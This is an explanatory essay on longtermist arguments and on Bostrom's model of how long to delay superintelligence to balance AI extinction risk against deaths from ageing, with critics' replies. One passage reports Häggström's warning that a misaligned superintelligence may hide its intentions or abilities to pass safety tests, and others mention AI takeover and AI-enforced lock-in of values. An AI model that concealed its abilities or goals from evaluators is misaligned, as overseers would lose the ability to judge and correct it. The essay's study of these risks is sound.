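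These examples show that convergence could fail, but not that it probably will. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, even if very few possible futures are near-best, reaching one could still be likely if enough powerful people aim for it.

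### Are the best uses of resources in a class of their own?

Dichotomy could also be true if the best way of using matter and energy were vastly better than almost any other. Forethought calls what this hypothetical best use would produce "valorium". If valorium were more than a thousand times as valuable as other likely products, even a pleasant future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison.

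The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the felt strength of light and sound grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. In Forethought's straw polls, people generally would not accept a 50 per cent risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Fear of death may explain some of those refusals, and minds unlike ours might be capable of much greater joy.

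Forethought is agnostic on this question. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) lean towards thinking the best uses of resources are far better than most others. They also think the future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a serious failure in one could remove most of the value.

Even so, Dichotomy would not follow, because different groups might divide up space. If people who produce valorium control a third of the galaxies and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is about a third as good as it could be. Raising the valorium producers' share from 33 to 34 per cent would then permanently add about one per cent of the best possible future's value, without changing existential risk. This argument seems the most persuasive part of Forethought's case, since it holds even if everything claimed about valorium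 is true.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives some weight to there being only two kinds of future, and some to there being a continuous range, should expect a range, unless the stakes are so much higher in the two-kinds case that it dominates the calculation. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to a view on which valorium is 100,000 times better than everything else, and more still to one on which it is ten billion times better, unless the probability of such views falls fast enough as the stakes rise. Forethought considers this a reason to distrust weighting views by their stakes in this way.

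### If moral value has a ceiling

The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that there may be a limit to how good the world can be. This claim is about the value of whole outcomes, and it can be true even if every individual would always want more.

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, with little suffering and no war. Few people would give up a guarantee of that world for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If value rises in proportion to the resources used, they should take the gamble. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what Moorhouse and MacAskill think possible. A ceiling on value would justify refusing the gamble.

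How much a loss of resources matters depends on how quickly value approaches its ceiling as resources increase. Suppose value equals 1 − e^(−R/k), where R is the amount of resources and k is the amount that brings value to 63 per cent of the ceiling. The table shows how value changes when 1 per cent of the cosmic endowment goes unused.

| Resources needed to reach 63 per cent of the ceiling (k) | Share of value lost |
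|---|---|
| A millionth of the endowment | practically none |
| A tenth of the endowment | 0.0005 per cent |
| The whole endowment | 0.58 per cent |
| 100 times the endowment | 0.995 per cent |

If a small share of the universe is enough to bring value near its ceiling, losing 1 per cent of the universe removes almost no value, while extinction still removes all of it. If the ceiling is far out of reach, value is practically linear in resources, and the 1 per cent loss is again about as bad as a percentage point of extinction risk. The argument for Maxipok works only if the ceiling is low enough that most surviving civilisations would come near it, but high enough that the world has not already done so.

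It also matters whether the ceiling applies to the whole universe or only to what humanity adds. The universe may contain so many other civilisations that everything humans could ever do would change total goodness only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so human achievements would again add value almost in proportion to their size. A ceiling on the whole universe also makes the right choice today depend on how happy distant aliens are, which Forethought finds absurd. A ceiling on humanity's contribution avoids this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it can lead someone to reject an option that offers a better chance of reaching any given level of total goodness.

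Even if there is a limit to how good the future can be, there may be no limit to how bad it can be, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times worse, however bad it was before. Forethought puts the number of reachable star systems at about 10²². If a utopia around one star comes close to the limit on goodness, a hell that fills all the others could be 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that hell would then make human survival bad in expectation, so a low limit on goodness would be an argument for extinction. Limiting badness as well avoids this result, but only by treating more suffering as almost harmless once there is already enough of it.

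Even if value has a lower limit as well as an upper one, a future near the upper limit may be hard to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of combining good and bad. The first subtracts all the bad from all the good and then applies the limit, so a small proportion of suffering in a huge happy civilisation hardly matters. The second, which they find more natural, applies a limit to each separately and then subtracts. On the second method, if a single happy star system gets more than halfway to the upper limit, a single miserable one gets more than halfway to the lower limit. One such system among 10²² would lose over half the possible value. On this view, leaving 1 per cent of the galaxies empty would lose almost no value, but allowing permanent cruelty in a single galaxy could be disastrous.

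Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling needs a way to weigh the two views against each other, and philosophers have no agreed method. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one. The cautious policy has a 90 per cent chance of leading to common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If value is linear, the ambitious policy has an expected value of about 0.6 and the cautious one about 0.05, where 1 is the value of the best feasible future. If value has a low ceiling and an equally low floor, the cautious policy is better, at 0.77 to 0.6. Which policy is better for someone unsure between these views therefore depends on how they convert one scale of value into the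 other.

### How far the future falls short

If futures do vary continuously, we also need to know how much room there is for improvement. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes for illustration that civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future will on average be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Raising that 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the 20 per cent risk, since either change would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value.

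According to Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), one percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as one of survival on these numbers. This is consistent with the earlier equivalence because a percentage point here is 1 per cent of the best feasible future, so going from 10 to 11 per cent makes the expected future 10 per cent better. A loss of 1 per cent of the expected future is still as bad as 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk.

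Forethought adds that the worlds people save from extinction may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent of the best, while a badly run world has a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. If someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world has a 95 per cent chance of being the badly run one. The rescued future is then worth an expected 1.9 per cent of the best, compared with an average of 10 per cent across the two worlds. The effect could go the other way if the same technology made the future both more dangerous and more valuable.

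These ratios don't measure how hard it is to improve the future. Forethought guesses that work on the future's quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, and treats these two factors as roughly cancelling out. MacAskill calls this difficulty the strongest argument against his position.

### The case for putting extinction first

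Extinction is permanent, but a bad constitution does permanent harm only if it survives every later reform, war and change of fashion. *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* therefore counts only "sticky" changes as changes of path. When survival is nearly certain, a 5 per cent flaw has to last for a fifth of the entire future to do as much damage as one percentage point of extinction risk. That is 200 million years if civilisation has a billion years ahead of it. A flaw that lasted 10,000 years, longer than any state so far, would do only 1/20,000 as much damage.

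This is a strong objection to most plans for improving the distant future, but a flaw can matter without being certain to last. If it has a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss is again 1 per cent. The dispute is therefore about whether any human decision this century could become permanent.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could permanently lock in a government or a set of values. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, keep copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Rulers might stop their own ageing, or design successors who share their values. Control of space could also last if a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, which Forethought thinks is plausible. The first division of the galaxies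 could then be permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but this is a judgement about technologies that do not yet exist.

Values established now might not last. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier work, objects that MacAskill confuses an immortal power taking over and imposing its values with competition gradually favouring whichever values spread best. Under competition, good values that people establish now could lose. The ability to redesign one's own mind might also make values less stable.

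Even a lasting change helps only if people can tell which direction is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that giving digital minds too few rights could be a moral disaster. But they also warn that full voting rights could let digital minds outvote humans and discard whatever is distinctively valuable about human life. People who disagree on such questions may cancel out one another's work, whereas nearly everyone wants to prevent extinction. If humanity survives, later generations will also have a chance to correct mistakes, unless someone has already made them permanent.

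Preventing extinction is also often easier in practice. A single country can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers, while rules for dividing up space need broad agreement. Participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025 repeatedly asked what anyone could do to improve a future in which humanity survives. Forethought itself notes that a new field may take years to produce results, and superintelligence may already exist by then.

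Forethought's best reply is that doubts about lasting influence also weaken part of the case for AI safety. On a view that counts only the far future, preventing an AI takeover is worthwhile only if a human civilisation would be better than the one the AIs would probably build. Someone who thinks nobody can make such comparisons therefore has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover, although saving the people it would kill is still an excellent reason.

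Similar doubts apply to extinction from other causes. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If such replacements were as good as humanity, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. A percentage point of extinction risk from a pandemic would then be as bad as a permanent loss of about 0.25 per cent.

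For a government considering a halt on AI, the danger of a permanent loss is mainly a reason to make sure that the halt can end. Forethought recommends that major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. It also lists delaying advanced AI among the ways to improve the future, because people would have more time to deliberate. Suppose the ten-year halt would make the future 8 per cent worse if its institutions became permanent. If they were certain to become permanent, the halt would be worse than building superintelligence now. But if a renewal clause cut the chance to one in four, the expected loss from this would be 2 per cent. The halt would then leave the future with 93 per cent of its full value in expectation, compared with 90 per cent for building superintelligence now.

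## How much risk of death from AI would people now alive have reason to accept?

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that someone who holds the person-affecting view has to balance speed against safety, because people now alive can die of old age as well as in a catastrophe. He thought it overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance that some of them would live to benefit from the settlement of space. Even a small chance of an immensely long life could be worth a great deal, but he did not work out how much danger that chance would justify.

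In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to quantify this balance for people now alive. His models leave out considerations he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

### Now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence at once or never. Bostrom assumes that without it, the average person has another 40 years to live. (He rounds the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30.) He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, a person can expect to live roughly another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

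If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, a person's expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 per cent.

The break-even risk is therefore about 97 per cent. It is higher if life afterwards is also better, and much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years.

| Remaining life if the launch goes well | Break-even risk if life is as good as now | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
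|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1 per cent | 98.6 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| 60 years | 33.3 per cent | 66.7 per cent | 93.3 per cent |

A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that 1,400 years seemed arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. He had wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high, because some opponents of AI had claimed the opposite.

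The 97 per cent figure applies only to a choice between now and never. A patient who would accept a 90 per cent risk of dying in surgery rather than go without it should still wait a month if waiting would lower the risk to 50 per cent.

### How long to wait

The second model lets people choose the launch date. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger, but some people die before the launch. If the launch comes t years from now, the expected remaining life of a person now alive is

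E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The symbols are:

- p₀, the probability that a launch today would kill everyone;
- r, the speed at which safety work reduces that probability, equal to −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year;
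- m₀, the hazard rate before the launch, meaning the probability per year of dying given survival so far, which Bostrom sets at 1/40;
- m₁, the hazard rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

Expected life is longest where E(t) stops rising, which happens at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year. Then r is 0.223, and the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.248 / 0.0243, or about 2.04. Its logarithm is 0.715, and dividing by 0.223 gives a wait of about 3.2 years. By then the risk has fallen to just under 10 per cent. Expected remaining life with this wait is about 1,169 years, compared with 1,120 for launching at once. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year.

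The wait depends on how fast safety improves, and the relationship is not a simple one. At an initial risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom finds that people should launch at once if the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, they should wait 9.4 years. If it falls by 99 per cent a year, they should wait about one year, since one year is enough. The longest waits come from very high initial risks that fall slowly. (At 95 per cent falling by 1 per cent a year, the paper's table gives 14.3 years, but a reader who recoded the model found that the formula gives 31.4.)

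Such a rule would not postpone the launch for ever, as long as safety work continues. Another reader worried that if people reran the model after a year and counted everyone then alive, the result might be another three-year wait. But the level of risk at which a launch becomes worthwhile stays the same, and a year of safety work has brought the actual risk closer to it, so the remaining wait is a year shorter.

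### Too many early deaths

A hazard rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But Bostrom also puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of 8.2 billion people. So the model's death rate in the first years is more than three times the real one.

The discrepancy arises because a person's risk of death is not constant over time. Half the world is younger than about 30, and most of those people will die several decades from now. A constant hazard rate gives the right average time until death, 40 years, but puts too many deaths early and too many late. It implies that 22 per cent of the people now alive, about 1.8 billion, would die in the next ten years, compared with about 620 million at 170,000 deaths a day, and that 8 per cent would still be alive in a century.

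This makes no difference to the 97 per cent, which depends only on the average, but it matters a great deal for a short wait. At the best launch date, the gain from waiting slightly longer equals the loss from the deaths that occur meanwhile, so the best date depends on the death rate around that time. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent instead of 2.5, the best wait in the worked case rises from 3.2 years to 8.6, and the risk at launch falls from about 10 per cent to 3. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the same change in the death rate raises the best wait from 8 months to 11.4 years.

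These corrected waits are slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it had reached 1 per cent by the launch, the waits would fall from 8.6 to 7.2 years and from 11.4 to 8.6 years. Both would still be several years longer than Bostrom's.

The assumed death rate also makes a large difference for the government that can halve a 10 per cent risk by waiting ten years. Launching now gives people an expected 1,260 years of life. With Bostrom's hazard rate, waiting gives them about 1,045, and even a perfectly safe launch after ten years would give only about 1,100. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, waiting gives them about 1,244, only 16 fewer than launching now, and they would do better to wait if the decade reduced the risk to below about 3.7 per cent rather than to 5.

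Most criticism of the paper concerns its moral premises, and the reader who recoded the model kept the 2.5 per cent. Yet the correction changes the practical advice more than many of Bostrom's later refinements. It makes a wait of several years much easier to justify, although the person-affecting case for speed remains because people die every year.

### Impatience and a better life

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is, even if they are certain to live through it. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life 40 years from now is worth about 30 per cent as much as one today. An expected 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while life without superintelligence is worth about 18. The break-even risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Extending the successful outcome from 1,400 years to a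 billion would raise the break-even risk by only about one percentage point.

Superintelligence might also make each year of life better. Bostrom gives a formula that includes discounting and the quality of life. The table applies it to an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a fifth each year, first with the death rate he assumes and then with the present one. The figures in brackets are the risks at launch.

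| Assumptions | Best wait if 2.5 per cent die each year | Best wait if 0.75 per cent die each year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life as good as now | 3.2 years (10 per cent) | 8.6 years (3 per cent) |
| 3 per cent discount rate, life as good as now | 3.7 years (9 per cent) | 9.1 years (3 per cent) |
| 3 per cent discount rate, life twice as good | 1.5 years (14 per cent) | 3.8 years (8 per cent) |
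| 3 per cent discount rate, life ten times as good | 4 months (19 per cent) | 1.9 years (13 per cent) |

The better life would be afterwards, the less time people should wait, but there is a limit. Even if that life were infinitely better, people would still want to improve their chance of reaching it, and with the lower death rate they should wait about a year and a half.

Discounting can either lengthen or shorten the wait. If life afterwards is no better than now, impatient people prefer to protect the years they already expect. But if it is much better, they also want it sooner. In Bostrom's tables, take an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is equally good, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good. (Diminishing returns on extra years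 make people more cautious.)

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably does not progress at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once developers have a system they could launch, researchers can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that stage, then slower progress once they have solved the easier problems. One of his eight scenarios runs as follows.

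| Stage | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone can build it | 5 years | 5 per cent |
| First months with the finished system | 0.3 years | 70 per cent |
| The next year | 1 year | 25 per cent |
| Later research | 5 years | 5 per cent |
| Everything after that | unlimited | 2 per cent |

In this scenario, an initial risk of 20 per cent falls to about 15 before the system exists. The best pause then lasts 9.4 months and reduces the risk to about 9 per cent. At an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, and developers launch at a risk of about 20 per cent. (These results assume a 3 per cent discount rate, a life twice as good as now, and mild diminishing returns.)

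Bostrom then supposes that people can also shorten the first stage. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, they should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it at a risk of about 10 per cent. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then take their time before full deployment.

The second half of the advice seems sound if the burst of progress is real, because a month of waiting then achieves much more than a month of waiting now. The first half depends on how much safety research can achieve beforehand. Suppose people choose between building the system now and building it in five years, with a 1.3-year pause either way. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent and with no discounting, they should build it now even if five more years of research would remove all the risk. At the present death rate,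 they should wait the five years if early research reduces the risk by more than about 7 per cent a year. On this simple count of life-years, they should therefore build now in those of Bostrom's scenarios that use 5 per cent and wait in those that use 10 per cent, although discounting and a better life afterwards would strengthen the case for building now.

The rates in the scenario are also assumptions, and nobody has observed the burst of progress. Safety research might go faster once researchers can study the real system, but studying a system capable of killing everyone could also be dangerous.

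Another version of the model adds safety tests. People do not know the initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. Before any test, the average risk is 50 per cent. Leaving aside any improvements between tests, passing the first test lowers it to about 20 per cent and passing a second lowers it to about 12, while failing the first raises it to about 80.

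People should then let test results decide the launch date instead of fixing it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In a scenario where the system already exists and later research goes faster, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk rises slightly, from 15 to 17 per cent. Testing still makes people better off in this scenario, because they can launch systems that pass repeatedly sooner.

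This works only if dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) may understand its situation well enough to hide its intentions or abilities. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than the model assumes, and launching early after several passes could be a serious mistake.

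### The old, the poor and the young

The best launch date for the average person may be bad for many individuals. In the worked case without discounting, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should accept the 20 per cent risk of death from AI immediately, and would accept up to 31 per cent. Someone whose chance of dying stays at 0.3 per cent a year should wait about 13 years, until the risk from AI falls to 1 per cent. People whose lives are bad now also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

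Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that this generally favours speed, because the old, sick and poor have the most reason to want an early launch. On average, people in poor countries are younger than people in rich countries but still have fewer years left to live.

The conclusion depends partly on who counts as worse off. If it is those with the fewest years left, the old get priority, which favours developing AI sooner. If it is those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get priority, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time.

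On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and more years add little. If so, it would be best to wait much longer before launching superintelligence, because an early launch would endanger the young for the sake of years that hardly count. Bostrom suspects that people find this view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. So even people in poor health at that age place a high value on time, though the study doesn't show how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

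### What the average hides

The models assume that everyone receives the longer life. One commenter on LessWrong asked what happens if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires receive it. In that case, average remaining life rises by about four hours, and the break-even risk falls to about one in 80,000.

Less extreme cases have a different problem. If a tenth of people get 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40, the average is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77 per cent. Yet nine people in ten would face a 77 per cent chance of death and gain nothing. When so much of the benefit goes to a few, a higher average doesn't show that most people have reason to accept the risk. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the paper's scope. The commenter's point seems right, and it means that the case for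 an early launch depends partly on who will receive the treatment, since people who won't receive it have no reason to hurry.

Another commenter compared a gamble that has a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone with a scheme that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases. The commenter argued that most people would find the scheme monstrous, and that the gamble is worse because the scheme at least leaves survivors who could have descendants.

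Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out diminishing returns and fairness. He added that killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the scheme produces extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they also show that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether to launch. The commenter noted that the more complex models can also imply launching at a high risk. For example, if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the timing formula implies launching when the risk reaches 32 per cent.

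AI might also lead to outcomes worse than death. A commenter called cousin_it thought that it might let a few powerful people hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of that life were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of risk of servitude would cancel one percentage point of the chance of success. With a 30 per cent chance of servitude, the greatest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97 per cent to 37 per cent. Another reader thought Bostrom had deliberately left such fates out as "arcane", but cousin_it's example requires only a tyrant with advanced technology.

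### What people want besides long lives

People now alive care about more than how long they themselves will live. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that they want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end, and that Bostrom's calculation leaves out these wishes almost entirely. His objection appeals to what existing people want, which someone concerned only with existing people might be expected to take into account. It therefore does not require anyone to adopt the total view.

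Bostrom replied that the paper does consider people's love for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He accepted that people also want the world to survive, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had left for later.

The first reply works for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the children people hope to have and their wish for someone to carry on after them. Postponing the second issue is reasonable in a philosophical exercise, but it means we cannot infer from the results what most people now alive would choose.

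The LessWrong user habryka compared the paper's perspective to that of a person willing to kill others to live longer. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and that he regards this one as a possible part of a more complex position. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if no future people exist.

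The evidence on this point is mixed. One commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it without qualifications. Falling birth rates may also suggest that people put their own lives first, but people have fewer children for many reasons, and having one child or none does not show indifference to humanity's survival.

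Even a moderate concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. The reader who recoded the model supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for everyone who might live later. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and expected remaining life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. The wait becomes at least four years in all of Bostrom's basic cases. The sacrifice may be smaller than this suggests, because at the present death rate people in the 20 per cent case would wait about 9 to 11 years for their own benefit alone.

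Häggström shares the objection about preferences. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks it paternalistic to impose a 95 per cent risk of death on people on the grounds that they have not understood what is on offer. He also objects that the paper does not discuss consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

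On LessWrong, Bostrom partly answered a similar complaint. He wrote that the patient makes the decision in the surgery comparison, but an analysis of the risks can still help her, and that people can study the effects of a launch without first agreeing on who should decide. This is true, but it does not meet Häggström's demand. A surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs her permission, and a launch would put billions of people at risk at once.

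Häggström suspects that the paper will still encourage haste, since Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could fail or do harm.

### Long life without superintelligence

Several readers asked why people should gamble on superintelligence if medicine might extend their lives without it. One pointed out that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that other research will defeat ageing within a few decades.

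The omission affects even the 97 per cent figure. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of living to receive such medicine anyway, and it would give them the same 1,400 years, average remaining life without superintelligence is 176 years. The break-even risk then falls to 87 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, the break-even risk falls to 49 per cent.

Bostrom also considers improvements in ordinary medicine. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for superintelligence, with a lower risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. He also tests a sudden fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 a year when the capability arrives. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause grows from 2.2 years to 7.4 at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and to 22 years at 1.5 per cent.

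Others suggested cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, someone who died during the wait would not have lost everything. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good way to justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. Treatments for ageing would be more popular, but progress has been slow and they would be hard to provide worldwide. AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early.

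## How do diminishing returns in a person's own preferences change the bargain?

The break-even risk of 97 per cent assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Few people seem to value years that way. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them immediately on tails, even with a bonus of 10,000 dollars for heads. Someone who valued every year equally would accept it.

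Returns can diminish for one good and not for another. A person might want to live as long as possible but have no use for a second galaxy, so an analysis should treat years of life and resources separately.

### Forty years or 1,400

Economists often describe diminishing returns with the function

u(T) = T^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where T is the number of years a person has left and γ, the curvature, lies between 0 and 1. At zero, every year is worth the same. The higher γ is, the less each further year adds. Immediate death means T = 0, which has a value of zero.

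Suppose someone can have 40 more years for certain, or take a gamble that kills her at once with probability x and otherwise gives her exactly 1,400 years. The two are equally good when (1 − x) × u(1,400) = u(40), so the break-even risk is

x = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

The table applies this formula and adds a bounded function, 1 − e^(−T/40), on which the first 40 years provide 63 per cent of the value that even an endless life could have. (The figures are illustrative calculations and do not come from Bostrom.)

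| Preference over years | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 35 times | 97 per cent |
| γ = 0.26 | 13.9 times | 93 per cent |
| γ = 0.5 | 5.9 times | 83 per cent |
| γ = 0.9 | 1.4 times | 30 per cent |
| Bounded | 1.6 times | 37 per cent |

Mildly diminishing returns barely change the answer because the possible gain in years is so large. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is about five doublings. Each doubling multiplies the value by 2 with linear preferences (γ = 0), by 1.67 at γ = 0.26, and by only 1.07 at γ = 0.9.

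If success brought a million years of life, the break-even risk would rise to 99.9 per cent at γ = 0.26 and from 30 to 64 per cent at γ = 0.9. For any γ below 1, a long enough life justifies almost any risk, but on the bounded function the limit stays at 37 per cent however long the life.

Diminishing returns also widen the gap between the risks that old and young people would accept. With linear preferences, someone with 8 years left would accept a risk of up to 99 per cent, and someone with 60 years left would accept up to 96 per cent. With the bounded function, these limits fall to 82 and 22 per cent.

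All these results depend on counting years from today. A 30-year-old could instead count from birth, and compare dying at 30 with dying at 70 or at 1,430. She has already had the years that add the most value, so the curve is flatter over the years at stake. At γ = 0.9, this raises her break-even risk from 30 to 81 per cent. At γ = 1, the function becomes a logarithm. Immediate death then has a value of minus infinity if she counts from today, so she should refuse even the small risk of crossing a road. If she counts from birth, her break-even risk is 78 per cent.

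### Longer waits

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies γ = 0.26 to the choice of a launch date. He first discounts future years at 3 per cent and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. A successful launch today is then worth about 65 years of life at present quality, and life without superintelligence about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never is 72 per cent with linear preferences and 61 per cent at γ = 0.26. Diminishing returns apply here only after discounting has removed most of the gain from a successful launch.

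The table shows some of the waits that Bostrom calculates.

| Initial risk and its yearly fall | Linear | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent, falling by 10 per cent | none | 1.8 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 20 per cent, falling by 50 per cent | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 50 per cent, falling by 1 per cent | none | 11.8 months | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
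| 50 per cent, falling by 10 per cent | 6.7 years | 7.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years |
| 80 per cent, falling by 1 per cent | 27.1 years | 30.0 years | 31.7 years | 33.0 years |

He concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. That is true of most rows, but in the third row the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 4.4 years. The extra safety explains only a small part of this change, since the risk falls only from 50 per cent to about 48 in that time. Most of the benefit is the 4.4 years of life before the launch. People who face a 50 per cent risk of death want to live a little longer first, because when diminishing returns are measured from today, the first few years add the most value.

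In an extreme case, where the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a thousandth each year, the best wait in the paper's model is 3.1 days. The utility curve is infinitely steep at zero, so three guaranteed days outweigh the tiny loss from postponing the prize. This result is a quirk of the formula and shouldn't guide anyone's plans.

The model also treats ordinary deaths during the wait differently from deaths at launch. Bostrom averages over ordinary deaths before he applies the curve, so a cancer death during the wait only lowers the average, while the curve applies in full to a death at launch. If the curve is instead applied to the life each person actually lives, both deaths count alike. The best wait in the fourth row is then about 7.6 years, which removes roughly half of the extra caution.

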